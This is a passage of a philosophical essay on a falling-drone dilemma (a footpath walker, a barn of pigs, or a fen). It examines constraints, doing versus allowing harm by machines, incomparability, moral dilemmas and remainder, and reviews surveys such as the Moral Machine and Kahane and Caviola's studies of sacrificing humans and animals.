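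She calls this the minimal doctrine. It still permits killing one zebra to save two. The full-blown doctrine adds constraints that protect the victim. In the falling-drone case, the minimal doctrine would let the ranger refuse to risk his own life for the pigs. Only the full-blown doctrine would make turning the drone on them harder to justify than letting it hit them.

### Whether a constraint could protect the fen

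Woollard's account does not give the fen this protection. She imagines a single-celled organism that moves around and reacts to its surroundings but feels nothing. Things go well or badly for it only in a semi-metaphorical sense, so its body does not belong to it in a way that constrains what others may do to it. The same is true of the fen and each moss in it. Steering into the fen might wrong its owner, or a town that depends on its water, but not the fen itself.

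There might be a constraint against destroying a fen even if nobody is wronged. To test this, we can ask whether it would be wrong to destroy one fen if that were the only way to save two others just like it. If a fen matters only because it is valuable, we should destroy the one. Someone who still thinks destroying it would be wrong seems to believe in a constraint that is owed to nobody.

That belief is more reasonable than it sounds. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something slightly better, and Kahane and Caviola found that people were weakly reluctant to destroy paintings to save more paintings. But the two fens we would lose by doing nothing also exist already and are just as hard to replace. Cohen's argument explains why we would regret destroying one fen to save them, but it does not clearly show that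 doing so would be wrong.

If there is a weak constraint against harming the pigs and none against harming the fen, the ranger has a reason to choose the fen that is separate from how much would be lost. He could think losing the fen would be slightly worse than losing the pigs and still steer into the fen, because doing so wrongs nobody.

The fen's value could still outweigh the constraint protecting the pigs. Project Isabella, which began in 1997, aimed to shoot every goat in the Galápagos because the goats were ruining the islands' ecosystem. Woollard notes that people widely accept this, although nobody would accept killing individual humans because our species is a threat. This suggests that ecological reasons outweigh constraints protecting animals more easily than those protecting humans, at least when the animals are causing the damage.

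### When the drone is already heading for the pigs

In the reversed case, the drone will fall on the barn unless the ranger steers it onto the footpath. The expected losses are still 180*w* human life-years in the barn and 12 on the path, so someone who cares only about outcomes should want the drone to land in the same place as before.

Someone who believes in constraints may think that steering harm towards a victim is harder to justify than letting it fall. Following Kagan's idea of strength, we can treat a constraint as a multiplier, so that the ranger may steer towards a victim only if he prevents more than *k* times the loss he causes. Purely for illustration, we can set *k* at 2 for pigs and 10 for people.

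- In the original case, he may steer into the barn only if 12 is more than 2 × 180*w*, so *w* must be below 1/30.
- In the swapped case, he may steer onto the path only if 180*w* is more than 10 × 12, so *w* must be above 2/3.

If *w* is between 1/30 and 2/3, he should leave the drone alone in both cases. Without the multipliers, both limits would be 1/15 and the default would not matter. At Rethink Priorities' median of 0.515, which is inside this range, the six views give these results:

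| View | Drone heading for the footpath | Drone heading for the barn |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Leave it: footpath | Steer: footpath |
| Kant's view | Steer: barn | Leave it: barn |
| Cross-species deontology | Leave it: footpath | Leave it: barn |
| Nozick's hybrid view | Leave it: footpath | Leave it: barn |
| Multi-level uniform deontology | Steer: barn | Leave it: barn |
| Multi-level weighted deontology, with these multipliers | Leave it: footpath | Leave it: barn |

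Nozick's hybrid leaves the walker in danger in the original case, although it is supposed to favour people. It forbids sacrificing her but gives no extra weight to rescuing her, and on these figures the pigs have more to lose. Someone who says that humans come first should therefore decide whether this means only that we must not harm humans, or also that we must accept almost any harm to animals to save humans.

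The weighted view permits sacrificing animals to save humans, so its result here may also look odd. The difference is that about 18 pigs would die to remove a 0.3 risk of the walker's death. If the walker were certain to die and the barn held only one pig, the ranger would save 40 human life-years, and the pig's weighted loss would be about 5. He could then steer into the barn, even after doubling the pig's loss.

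Risk is a problem for all the views with constraints. A ban on imposing any risk of death would make it wrong to drive a car, so even a strict constraint must ignore some risks, and it is hard to say which. The multiplier sets a threshold, but not necessarily a good one. Under it, the ranger in the swapped case may steer towards the walker if her chance of dying is below about 0.23. Lowering that threshold to 0.01 would require a multiplier for people of about 232.

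### When designers have chosen every course

In a real failure, there may be no ranger. The drone will follow its software and will stay on course only if its designers let it. This makes it less clear that staying on course merely allows harm.

Beard argues in *The problem with the trolley problem* that the trolley problem is irrelevant to self-driving cars because they have no intentions or free will. He thinks that for a machine, harming someone and failing to prevent the harm are morally equivalent. He is right that a drone does not intend anything, which makes double effect hard to apply to the drone, though its designers do have intentions. But a driver can kill someone without intending to, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not depend on intention in the same way.

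Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, whose work Woollard discusses, also deny that such machines are agents. They consider the machines closer to natural disasters and conclude that it would be best if machines produced the best outcomes. But they do not think this automatically permits us to build such machines. If an engineer designs a robot that will kill Agatha, that seems about as bad as killing her himself. Christian List, by contrast, thinks machines could become responsible moral agents, in which case constraints would apply to them fairly directly.

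Woollard thinks we need some constraint against doing harm, whichever side is right. Suppose a driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is stuck in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it continues, it will kill the pedestrian. It clearly must stop. A rule that only minimised deaths could not explain this, since one person dies either way. The simplest explanation is that the car would be doing harm by continuing, even though it would only be staying on course.

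A machine that could have prevented a harm has not necessarily done that harm. Warren Quinn argued that we can do harm through an object if we control it and intend its harmful action, as when someone lets his train run over a person because he wants to reach five others in time to save them. Woollard objects that if I see a log rolling towards my enemy and choose not to stop it, I only allow the harm, even if I intend it. Because we treat a car almost as part of the driver's body, a driver who freezes while her car skids into a pedestrian does harm without intending it.

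Nobody has quite that relationship with a driverless car. Woollard thinks we may need conventions to settle whose behaviour the car's movements count as, and that more than one convention may be reasonable. Treating "stay on course" as nobody's decision seems hard to defend. Stanford CIS points out that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to think. A designer who writes "never steer" chooses who will face the danger, as does one who writes "always steer into the barn".

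Allowing harm is also harder to justify for a machine than for a person. The philosopher Geoff Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car could save the crowd by ramming the motorcyclist, which would kill him, but Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require this. Woollard asks who would be making the sacrifice if the car were empty. A person may refuse to put her body at other people's service, but that reason doesn't apply to an empty car or to a cargo drone that is about to crash anyway. This leaves open whether ramming the motorcyclist is permissible at all. The constraints that protect the walker and perhaps the pigs still apply, because those constraints depend on the victims.

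The drone's choice then depends heavily on whether staying on course counts as doing harm. If staying on course only allows harm, the drone should do what the ranger would do and, with the multipliers above, stay on course in both cases. If it does harm, the constraints apply to both options, as they would for Foot's driver. The pigs' losses then count as 2 × 180*w* and the walker's as 10 × 12, so the break-even point is *w* = 1/3. At a weight of 0.515, a drone already heading for the barn should turn towards the walker. Someone who cannot accept that could give people a stronger constraint, give pigs a lower weight or, like Regan, refuse to add the pigs' losses together.

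## Whether the three losses can be compared, and what is owed afterwards

The break-even points worked out so far depend on *w*, and there is no agreed equivalent of *w* for the fen. This might mean only that the fen's value is hard to measure, or it might mean that the fen and the pigs cannot be ranked at all.

### No common unit and no ranking

Philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for both problems. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping the word for values with no common unit of measurement. She calls options incomparable when they cannot be ranked, even roughly.

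Two losses can be comparable even if no common unit measures both. The word "incommensurable" goes back to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that if the side of a square is one unit long, no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of its diagonal. They could still see that the diagonal is longer than the side. Likewise, we can know that killing the walker would be worse than crushing a square metre of common moss, even if we don't know how much moss would be worth her life.

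Chang also points out that one thing can be better than another only with respect to some consideration, which she calls the covering consideration. The barn is the worse place to crash with respect to animal suffering, and the fen is worse with respect to rare plants. It is difficult to say which is worse overall, when suffering and rarity both matter.

### Moving one pig out of the barn

Suppose a ranger has ruled out the footpath and is choosing between the barn and the fen. He knows all the numbers, and neither crash seems worse to him than the other. He might conclude that they are equally bad. The small-improvement argument tries to show that they are not:

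1. Hitting the barn with 20 pigs in it is neither better nor worse than hitting the fen.
2. Hitting the barn with 19 pigs in it is better than hitting it with 20.
3. Hitting the barn with 19 pigs in it is still not better than hitting the fen.
4. So hitting the barn with 20 pigs in it and hitting the fen are not equally bad.

If the two losses had been equally bad, taking one pig out would have made one loss less bad than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's version, in which someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

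Singer would reject the first premise, because he would send the drone into the fen. The ranger might reject the third if he thinks a pig's life is enough to break any tie. We could then try a smaller improvement, such as replacing one pig with an older one that has nine years to live instead of ten. The two crashes were equally bad only if every improvement, however small, settles the matter.

Even if all the premises seem true, the ranger may just not know which crash is worse. If he can judge the fen's value only to within about five pigs, moving one pig will not help him decide, though learning how many similar fens are left might. Ignorance explains his hesitation as well as incomparability does, and the argument cannot rule it out.

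Another reply is that "worse" is vague. Perhaps hitting the fen is clearly worse than hitting a barn with one pig in it, and clearly less bad than hitting a barn with 1,000. There may be no exact number of pigs at which the barn becomes the worse place to crash, just as there is no exact number of hairs that separates bald people from everyone else. Twenty pigs could be a borderline case. On this view, either hitting the fen is worse, hitting the barn is worse, or they are equally bad, but it is indeterminate which. If the crashes were incomparable, all three claims would be false.

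### Parity

In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang instead argues that two things can be on a par, as well as better, worse or equally good. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to have been exactly equal, but it still makes sense to compare their creativity.

To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, Chang imagines a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference of one kind cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

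The same reasoning applies to the barn. Hitting an empty barn is clearly better than hitting the fen, so those two crashes are comparable. If adding one pig can't make them incomparable, then adding 20, one at a time, can't either.

This looks like the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap being a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's reasoning depends on the vagueness of "comparable" much as the puzzle depends on the vagueness of "heap". *Parity and Comparability* (2016) objects that her principle about small differences may assume what she wants to prove. Someone who believes in incomparability already thinks it starts somewhere in the series, even if nobody can say where.

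I don't think the barn and fen case is a strong reason to believe in a fourth relation, because ignorance and vagueness explain the ranger's hesitation without one.

Surveying the fen before drones fly over it may help if the ranger is merely ignorant, but it may not settle anything if the ranking is vague, or if the two crashes are on a par or incomparable.

### Choosing without a ranking

According to the Stanford entry on incommensurable values, some philosophers think that a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. If the losses cannot be compared, the ranger could not justify either crash by this standard. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that the option be no worse than any alternative, which would let the ranger choose either. Sen's standard suits this case better, because the drone will crash even if the ranger refuses to choose.

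Choosing freely between two sites when neither is worse can lead to trouble over several decisions. Suppose an operator has listed a barn with 19 pigs as her drone's emergency landing site. She replaces it with a fen, since neither is worse. Later she replaces the fen with a barn that holds 20 pigs, again because neither is worse. Each change seems permissible, but she has ended up with a worse site than she started with.

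The philosopher John Broome replies that people may change their minds if they disown the earlier decision, but he finds it puzzling to endorse both decisions at the same time. A designer who writes one rule for every failure endorses all the rule's results at once, so the rule should not switch back and forth between barns and fens in this way.

Caspar Hare describes another problem, which arises when chance affects the outcome. In a version with drones, an operator must choose between two emergency programs, and the wind is equally likely to blow from the north or the south.

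| Program | In a north wind | In a south wind |
|---|---|---|
| A | Barn with 19 pigs | Fen, after botanists have saved some of its seeds |
| B | Fen, with no seeds saved | Barn with 20 pigs |

Both programs give the barn and the fen an even chance of being hit, but program A makes each loss slightly less bad. Yet if neither small improvement is enough to rank one loss above the other, program A's result is not better than program B's in either wind. Hare thinks we should choose the equivalent of program A anyway. That seems right, and it means that some choices involving pigs and fens are not arbitrary, even without a ranking between the two.

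### Whether every option is wrong

In a genuine moral dilemma, someone ought to do each of two or more things and can do any one of them, but can't do them all. None of these duties overrides the others, so whatever the person does, they do something wrong. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes Thomas Nagel's argument that dilemmas can arise because we can't always compare the sources of value behind our duties.

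Incomparability alone does not show that the ranger acts wrongly whichever crash they choose. If neither crash is worse, the ranger may only have a duty to choose either one. We don't think a donor acts wrongly by choosing one of two equally deserving charities. But the donor is choosing whom to help, while the ranger is choosing whom or what to harm, and it is less obvious that having no better option makes harming the pigs acceptable.

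Many philosophers reject genuine dilemmas because they seem to make our duties contradictory. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the ranger has duties concerning all three possible crash sites:

1. He ought to keep the drone off the footpath, he ought to keep it off the barn, and he ought to keep it off the fen.
2. He can't do all three.
3. If someone ought to do each of several things, they ought to do all of them.
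4. So he ought to do all three.
5. If someone ought to do something, they can do it.
6. So he can do all three, which contradicts the second premise.

The third premise is the principle of agglomeration, and the fifth is the principle that "ought" implies "can". Fives (2024) explains that Bernard Williams thought modern moral philosophers needed both principles to deny that Agamemnon could be obliged to sacrifice his daughter and also obliged not to.

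Williams rejected agglomeration, the principle that if someone ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. Similar principles fail elsewhere, since it might be sensible to hire either of two managers but foolish to hire both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that dilemmas are possible but thinks Williams went too far by rejecting every use of the principle. If the ranger ought to call an ambulance and ought to warn the walker, and has time for both, he surely ought to do both. Beirlaen therefore lets duties combine only when the person can carry them out together.

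Ruth Barcan Marcus instead questioned the charge of inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* quotes her proposal that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world where people can always obey all of them. Rules against crashing drones into people, pigs and fens are consistent by this definition, because there is a possible world in which drones never fail. But her proposal does not answer the argument about this ranger, so anyone who thinks he has all three duties must still reject agglomeration or the principle that "ought" implies "can".

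Rejecting agglomeration may not be enough either. Suppose the drone can no longer reach the footpath and must hit the barn or the fen. If the ranger ought to spare the fen, and can do so only by hitting the barn, then it seems he ought to hit the barn. But he also ought not to hit it, so the same act is both required and forbidden. According to the Stanford entry on dilemmas, this argument is stronger because its principles are harder to deny.

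Defenders of dilemmas often reply that a duty to do something doesn't always extend to everything it involves. A paramedic ought to treat a wounded man, and this involves the man being wounded, but it doesn't follow that the man ought to be wounded. The parallel is weak because the paramedic doesn't choose the wound, while the ranger would be choosing to hit the barn.

### Ross's alternative

The British philosopher W. D. Ross avoided the contradiction without giving up either principle. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he defines a prima facie duty as a feature of an act that would make the act our actual duty if nothing else of moral importance were involved. Keeping a promise is usually our duty, for example, but preventing a serious accident can matter more than keeping a trivial promise.

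On this account, the ranger has several prima facie duties but only one actual duty, which is to do whatever matters most in the circumstances. If two options are exactly balanced, his actual duty can be to take one or the other. The first premise of the argument is therefore false as a claim about actual duties.

Ross thought the duty not to harm others was generally stricter than the duty to help them. He also recognised a duty to benefit any being whose virtue, intelligence or pleasure we can improve. That plausibly includes pigs but not fens, so his list of duties contains none owed to the fen itself, although he did not claim the list was complete.

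W. D. Ross offered no formula for weighing duties. He thought we have to study the situation and form a considered opinion, which he admitted was never more than an opinion. He replied to critics that consequentialists have the same problem when they compare knowledge with pleasure. This reply is fair, but it doesn't give an engineer a number to use.

Ross's approach still seems to best explain why a ranger who chooses carefully need not have done wrong. Lisa Tessman disagrees about some cases, arguing that some moral requirements are non-negotiable because violating them causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. If sparing the walker and sparing the pigs were both requirements of this kind, the ranger would fail morally whatever he did. But imposing a 0.3 risk of death does not obviously violate such a requirement, since people impose smaller risks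 of death on each other whenever they drive.

### What remains after the best choice

Ross thought that someone who was right to break a promise should still make it up to the other person somehow. The overridden duty leaves a moral remainder. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) accepts that people may owe an explanation, an apology or compensation after violating an obligation, but denies that this proves they faced a genuine dilemma. We can therefore believe in moral remainder without thinking that the ranger did wrong.

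Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes the "obvious question" of what we should do from the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. She argues that cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question but often hides the tragic one.

An operator who compares 12 human life-years with 180*w* may learn where the drone should crash and then consider the matter closed. If she also asked the tragic question, she would wonder why she was flying drones over the barn, the fen and the footpath at all. Nussbaum thinks that facing this question helps people design a society in which such choices arise less often. She applies the idea to citizens' basic entitlements, so extending it to pigs and fens requires a further argument. But the advice about design is useful even to someone who agrees with Ross that choosing the best option is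 not wrong.

Batavia, Nelson and Wallach (2020), in *The moral residue of conservation*, extend the idea of moral residue to animals and species. In 2013, US government biologists began shooting barred owls to reduce competition with the threatened northern spotted owl, and they had killed 2,435 by the time of the article. Conservationists ought to protect threatened species and ought not to attack the vital interests of sentient animals. If they can save one kind of owl only by killing the other, they can't meet both requirements. Batavia and colleagues say the unmet requirement remains as a residue even when the decision was defensible, and they recommend grief as a response.

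They try to avoid the contradiction by pointing out that "ought" sometimes means only that something would be good to do. A person can say that she ought to clean the house and ought to wash the car without meaning that she must do both now. But in that sense of "ought", leaving the car dirty is not a moral failure, and it is unclear why killing the owls would be even a partial one. If "ought" means something stronger, the contradiction returns. Ross's account avoids this difficulty because an overridden duty can leave something owed without making the decision a failure.

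Batavia and colleagues also insist that grief does not excuse a bad decision. For example, they say it is simply wrong for programmes to keep killing rabbits in Australia when this neither controls their numbers nor helps other species. Similarly, a company that knows its drones have faulty motors and keeps flying them over the barn cannot justify the next crash by pointing out that every landing site was bad.

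### Whether remainder is only a feeling

Some philosophers have used the way people feel afterwards to try to prove that dilemmas exist. Sartre's student would feel guilty about abandoning his mother if he joined the Free French, and guilty about not fighting if he stayed with her. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he will do wrong either way.

Opponents reply that the student should feel regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. The Stanford entry on dilemmas gives the example of an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will regret the pain she causes but has no reason to think she acted wrongly. Insisting that the student should feel guilt, not just regret, assumes the conclusion.

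People can also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. The entry describes a careful driver who kills a boy whose sled slides under the car. The driver could not have seen the boy coming, but we can understand why he feels guilty, and we might be disturbed if he felt nothing. Strong feelings are therefore poor evidence that someone acted wrongly.

Moral remainder is more than a feeling, and feeling bad doesn't by itself show that something is owed. Duties can remain even when nobody feels bad. For example, someone who breaks a promise for a good reason should still explain why, even if neither person is upset. Similarly, if the drone hits the barn, the surviving pigs will need a vet whether or not the ranger feels sad.

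The drone's operator has a responsibility that a passer-by lacks to pay for the injured pigs' vet, because its drone caused the injuries. A sceptic could answer that anyone nearby should help injured pigs, so their need for a vet has nothing to do with the choice that injured them. That general duty explains why somebody should call a vet, but not why the operator should pay the bill.

Batavia and colleagues think that grief also matters. They suggest it may motivate people to avoid similar choices, just as physical pain warns us about an injury, though they say this still needs investigating. They also argue that it is inappropriate to cause serious harm with indifference, even if grief would achieve nothing. This is plausible for people, but if a machine made the choice, grief can't be all there is to moral remainder.

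### What is owed when a machine made the choice

People and companies have to do what is owed, because flight software cannot apologise sincerely or pay a vet. The operator is the obvious party to deal with those affected, because it chose to fly there and benefited from the flight. The designers have to correct the software, since the operator may be unable to.

Operators may owe more if they caused the emergency. Ross recognised a separate duty of reparation for wrongful acts, and Batavia and colleagues cite Thomas Aquinas's idea that an earlier wrong can trap someone in a later moral conflict. If the operator skipped an inspection that would have found the fault, it owes reparation for skipping it, even if the drone then chose the best place to crash.

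Suppose the drone steers into the barn to avoid the walker and the fen. What is owed would include at least the following:

- **A record of the overridden claim.** The drone should store the options it considered, its estimates of the risks and the rule it used. Investigators need to be able to tell whether it detected the pigs and gave them less weight, failed to detect them, or had no way of counting them at all. These are different faults, and each needs a different correction.
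- **An explanation.** The operator should explain the decision to the sanctuary's staff in terms they can question. Had the drone stayed on course and missed the walker, she would have been owed an explanation too, because someone had exposed her to a 0.3 chance of death. Nobody can explain anything to the pigs, but their keepers can ask questions on their behalf.
- **Compensation.** Paying for a new barn compensates its owner and does nothing for the pigs. On average two of the 20 would survive, and the operator could pay for their treatment and lifelong care. It cannot compensate the pigs that died. Helping other pigs might be a good way to acknowledge the loss, but it would not repay the dead ones.
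- **Restoration.** The operator should rebuild the sanctuary so that it can care for animals again. If the drone had hit the fen instead, restoration would mean blocking drains, replacing lost plants and protecting what was left of the peat. Someone who values the fen only for clean water might accept a treatment plant as a replacement, but an ecocentrist would not. Even a successful restoration could take centuries to replace the peat.
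- **A change that makes recurrence less likely.** The company should find out why the drone failed and change its maintenance, its routes or its software. Otherwise it may come to treat compensation as a normal cost of flying over the barn.

Preventing failures also avoids the problem of comparing the losses. Halving the number of failures, with everything else unchanged, would halve the expected harm to walkers, pigs and fens, and nobody would need to know how many pigs a fen is worth. If a safe landing site turns out to have been overlooked in an emergency, the correction should likewise be to prevent the same oversight, because the drone never had to choose a victim.

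## What people and language models choose

Philosophers who write about animals often appeal to what most people think. Kagan, for example, expects most of us to accept killing one rabbit to save five others. Psychologists have tested several such claims, but with scenarios about driverless cars, epidemics and sinking boats instead of falling drones. Researchers have since asked language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, many of the same questions.

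### The Moral Machine

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, an online game in which a driverless car is about to crash and the user decides which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

The game varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing the road legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Two of the 13 dilemmas in each session focused on species, with between one and five humans facing an equal number of pets (dogs and cats). The results therefore show how people choose between equal numbers of humans and pets, but not how many pets they would sacrifice to save one human. The game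 had no farm animals.

For each of nine factors, Awad and colleagues calculated the gap between the probability that users spared one kind of character and the probability that they spared the other. The gap in favour of humans over pets was the largest, exceeding the gap of 0.49 in favour of the young. Since users had to spare one side, a gap of 0.5 means that they spared the humans in three dilemmas out of four, so they spared the pets in at most about a quarter.

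That is still more often than we would expect if everyone gave human life lexical priority. In comparisons of single characters, users spared dogs slightly more often than criminals, and cats least of all. Some of these choices may have been jokes, since nobody would die whatever the users clicked.

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster, which contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, than in the Western and Eastern clusters. This result is relative to the other clusters, so it does not mean that people in the Southern cluster preferred pets. More religious users favoured humans somewhat more strongly than less religious users did, but both groups favoured humans.

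Users of the game had only a slight preference for letting the car stay on course, the weakest of the nine preferences measured. This is some evidence that most people don't think it much worse to steer harm towards a victim than to let harm happen. But users were judging what a car should do, and they might hold a ranger to a different standard.

The users were volunteers, and those who gave their details were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population, the order of the effects hardly changed. For the falling-drone case, a bigger limitation is that every death in the game was certain, so nobody had to weigh a 0.3 risk to a person against the near-certain deaths of animals.

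### Whether forced choices distort the answers

Users of the Moral Machine could not say that a factor should make no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this made people seem to want unequal treatment. They surveyed about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent chose women. Other participants could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9 per cent did.

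In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing but the third, equal treatment, did not. A car that treats children and elderly people equally could also be described as killing them indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had tried a version in which all three options mentioned killing, and support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. But 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender, so wording does not explain the whole result.

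Bigman and Gray left species out of their survey, so it did not test the preference for humans over animals. In the study by Awad and colleagues, users could set a slider after a session anywhere between saving humans and saving pets, with the midpoint meaning no preference. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one of their nine sliders, the answers clearly favoured humans. Each slider started near the preference suggested by the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, but the pattern was similar among users who moved the species slider. By contrast, the preference for people of high social status disappeared when users could indicate no preference.

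The preference for humans over pets is probably not a product of forced choices. Equal treatment is also harder to define for humans and animals than for men and women. Someone who wants the drone to treat humans and pigs equally might want it to count deaths, to give similar interests the same weight, as Singer does, or to draw lots between the footpath and the barn. These methods can lead the drone to crash in different places.

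### Killing a few to save more

Kahane and Caviola describe ten studies, with 4,662 participants in all, of how strongly people object to sacrificing humans and animals. In one study, 918 people imagined a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless scientists developed a vaccine. Developing it would require infecting ten healthy individuals of the same species, who would all die. Each participant read about one species and rated the sacrifice from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average rating was 2.85 for humans and 4.85 for pigs.

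The participants also said how many individuals the scientists would have to save for it to be right to kill ten. They could answer that no number would be enough.

| Species | Said killing ten is never right | Average number to save, among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 65% | 201 |
| Pandas | 34% | 64 |
| Dogs | 36% | 60 |
| Squirrels | 39% | 59 |
| Chimpanzees | 30% | 53 |
| Pigs | 25% | 51 |

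We can estimate the strength of people's constraints from these numbers. Among those who would ever allow the sacrifice, the scientists must save about 20 humans for each one they kill, but only about five pigs for each pig. If we use 20 and 5 as the multipliers in the falling-drone case, instead of the illustrative 10 and 2, the ranger may steer from the footpath into the barn only if *w* is below 1/75. In the reversed case, he may steer from the barn onto the footpath only if *w* is above 4/3, meaning that a year of a pig's life counts for more than a year of the walker's. For any weight in between, he should leave the drone alone. But the right multipliers for a crash may be lower, because the scientists use their victims as a means, whereas the pigs in the barn would die as a side effect.

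A separate study asked for yes-or-no answers and mixed the species.

| Sacrifice | Said it is right | Said it is never right, whatever the number saved |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 10 humans to save 100 pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| Kill 10 humans to save 100 humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Kill 10 pigs to save 100 pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
| Kill 10 pigs to save 100 humans | 83.8% | 14.8% |

When the victims were pigs, it made little difference whether their deaths saved humans or other pigs. The wording of the question may matter more. In the vaccine study, 65 per cent said that killing ten humans to save other humans is never right, but only 46.5 per cent said so in this study, where the question did not explain how the ten would die.

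Kagan was therefore right that most people would kill a few animals to save more of the same kind. But he expected them to do so comfortably, and a rating of 4.85 is only a little above the midpoint of 4. Kahane and Caviola take this as a sign of a weak constraint against harming animals, but it could also mean that people were unsure. A study of 124 people provides better evidence because it statistically separated reluctance to harm the few from the wish to save the many. The wish was about as strong for animals as for humans, but the reluctance was much weaker for animals.

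Answers to imaginary cases may not match what people do. At Oxford, 208 students heard about a research project that would cause pain to 50 human infants or 50 young pigs to help thousands of others of the same species. The students thought the fictional project was real, and they could give part of their £3 payment to a campaign against it. They gave an average of 52 pence to stop the research on infants and 21 pence to stop it on pigs.

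### Capacity or species

People may protect humans more because they think humans have more developed minds or can suffer more. Kahane and Caviola tested both explanations with cases like those in the argument from species overlap. Some participants considered killing ten chimpanzees to save 100, and others considered killing ten humans to save 100, where the humans were described as so severely impaired that their cognitive capacities were lower than those of chimpanzees. On average, participants rated sacrificing the chimpanzees 6.72, close to "absolutely right", and sacrificing the humans 3.64.

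Another study compared puppies with patients in a persistent vegetative state who had permanently lost the capacity for pleasure and pain. Participants thought it more wrong to sacrifice the patients than the puppies, though the difference was smaller (3.10 against 3.80).

Kahane and Caviola conclude that people care about species membership itself. Capacities still mattered, since people objected more strongly to harming animals they thought were more intelligent or more able to suffer. The vegetative-state result might also reflect concern for the patients' families, or doubt that doctors could be sure the patients felt nothing.

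### One human against a hundred animals

Kahane, Caviola and the psychologists Matti Wilks and Paul Bloom asked 224 adults and 249 children, aged about five to ten, whether to save one human or a number of dogs or pigs. Sixty-one per cent of the adults chose to save the human over 100 dogs, and more than 77 per cent did so over 100 pigs.

Saving one human over 100 pigs sacrifices more pigs per human life than steering into the barn would in the falling-drone case. Steering would kill about 18 pigs to remove a 0.3 chance of one human death, or about 60 pigs per expected human life saved. Someone who would save one human over 100 pigs, and who discounts harms by their probability, should therefore steer. But these adults were choosing whom to rescue, and they may be less willing to steer a drone towards pigs that were in no danger.

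The adults' answers are also far from the published estimates of pigs' welfare. Under Rethink Priorities' median estimate and the life-years in the falling-drone case, eight pigs would outweigh one human, but most adults did not think 100 were enough. Some may have thought a pig has very little to lose, while others may have refused, like Regan, to add the pigs' losses together, but the study cannot distinguish these reasons.

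Children chose very differently from adults. Seventy-one per cent of children chose to save 100 dogs rather than one human, and 35 per cent chose the dog even when there was only one. For pigs, the figures were 53 and 18 per cent. Yet children and adults gave broadly similar ratings of how well humans and animals can think and feel.

Kahane and Caviola infer that a strong preference for humans develops late, probably in adolescence. They suggest that older children may come to value animals less to feel comfortable about eating them. This is plausible, but the children's choices in boat-type dilemmas do not test it. Other changes that come with growing up could also explain the preference, such as a better understanding of how a human death affects other people.

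### Pain and death

The falling-drone case measures the pigs' loss in years of life and leaves out their suffering as they die. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) suggests that people care more about the suffering. Its 149 participants compared someone who kills victims painlessly for fun with someone who tortures them for fun and then releases them. On average, they thought that torturing animals was worse than killing them, but that killing humans was worse than torturing them.

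A second experiment, with 161 students, only partly confirmed this. Participants judged 11 animals and 11 kinds of people, such as a baby, a doctor and a bus driver. They thought torture was worse than killing for all the animals, but also for seven of the 11 kinds of people. For the other four, they had no clear preference. Participants were still more likely to consider killing worse when the victim was human.

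Myers and colleagues think that how people perceive victims' minds explains part of this. The more a victim seemed able to think and plan, the worse killing seemed compared with torture, and the more it seemed able to feel, the worse torture seemed. In a third experiment, participants compared the killing or the torture of different victims. After the researchers allowed for how much a victim seemed able to feel, whether the victim was human still affected judgements about killing but had almost no effect on judgements about torture. That experiment included only one human victim, described only as a person, so the results may not apply to people in general.

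Both villains in these experiments acted for fun, unlike anyone in the falling-drone case. Still, if people judge accidents similarly, they will care whether the crash kills the pigs instantly or starts a fire. The pigs could lose 180 life-years either way, so a designer who counts only life-years will miss the difference.

### Things that cannot feel

None of these studies includes an ecosystem as an option, so they do not show where people would send the drone if it could hit the fen. The nearest comparison is a study of 603 Americans that Kahane and Caviola describe. One group considered whether to destroy ten paintings to save 100 others, and answered the same question about chairs. Their average rating on the seven-point scale was 5.83, compared with 4.70 in a group asked about sacrificing dogs and pigs and 3.28 in a group asked about sacrificing humans.

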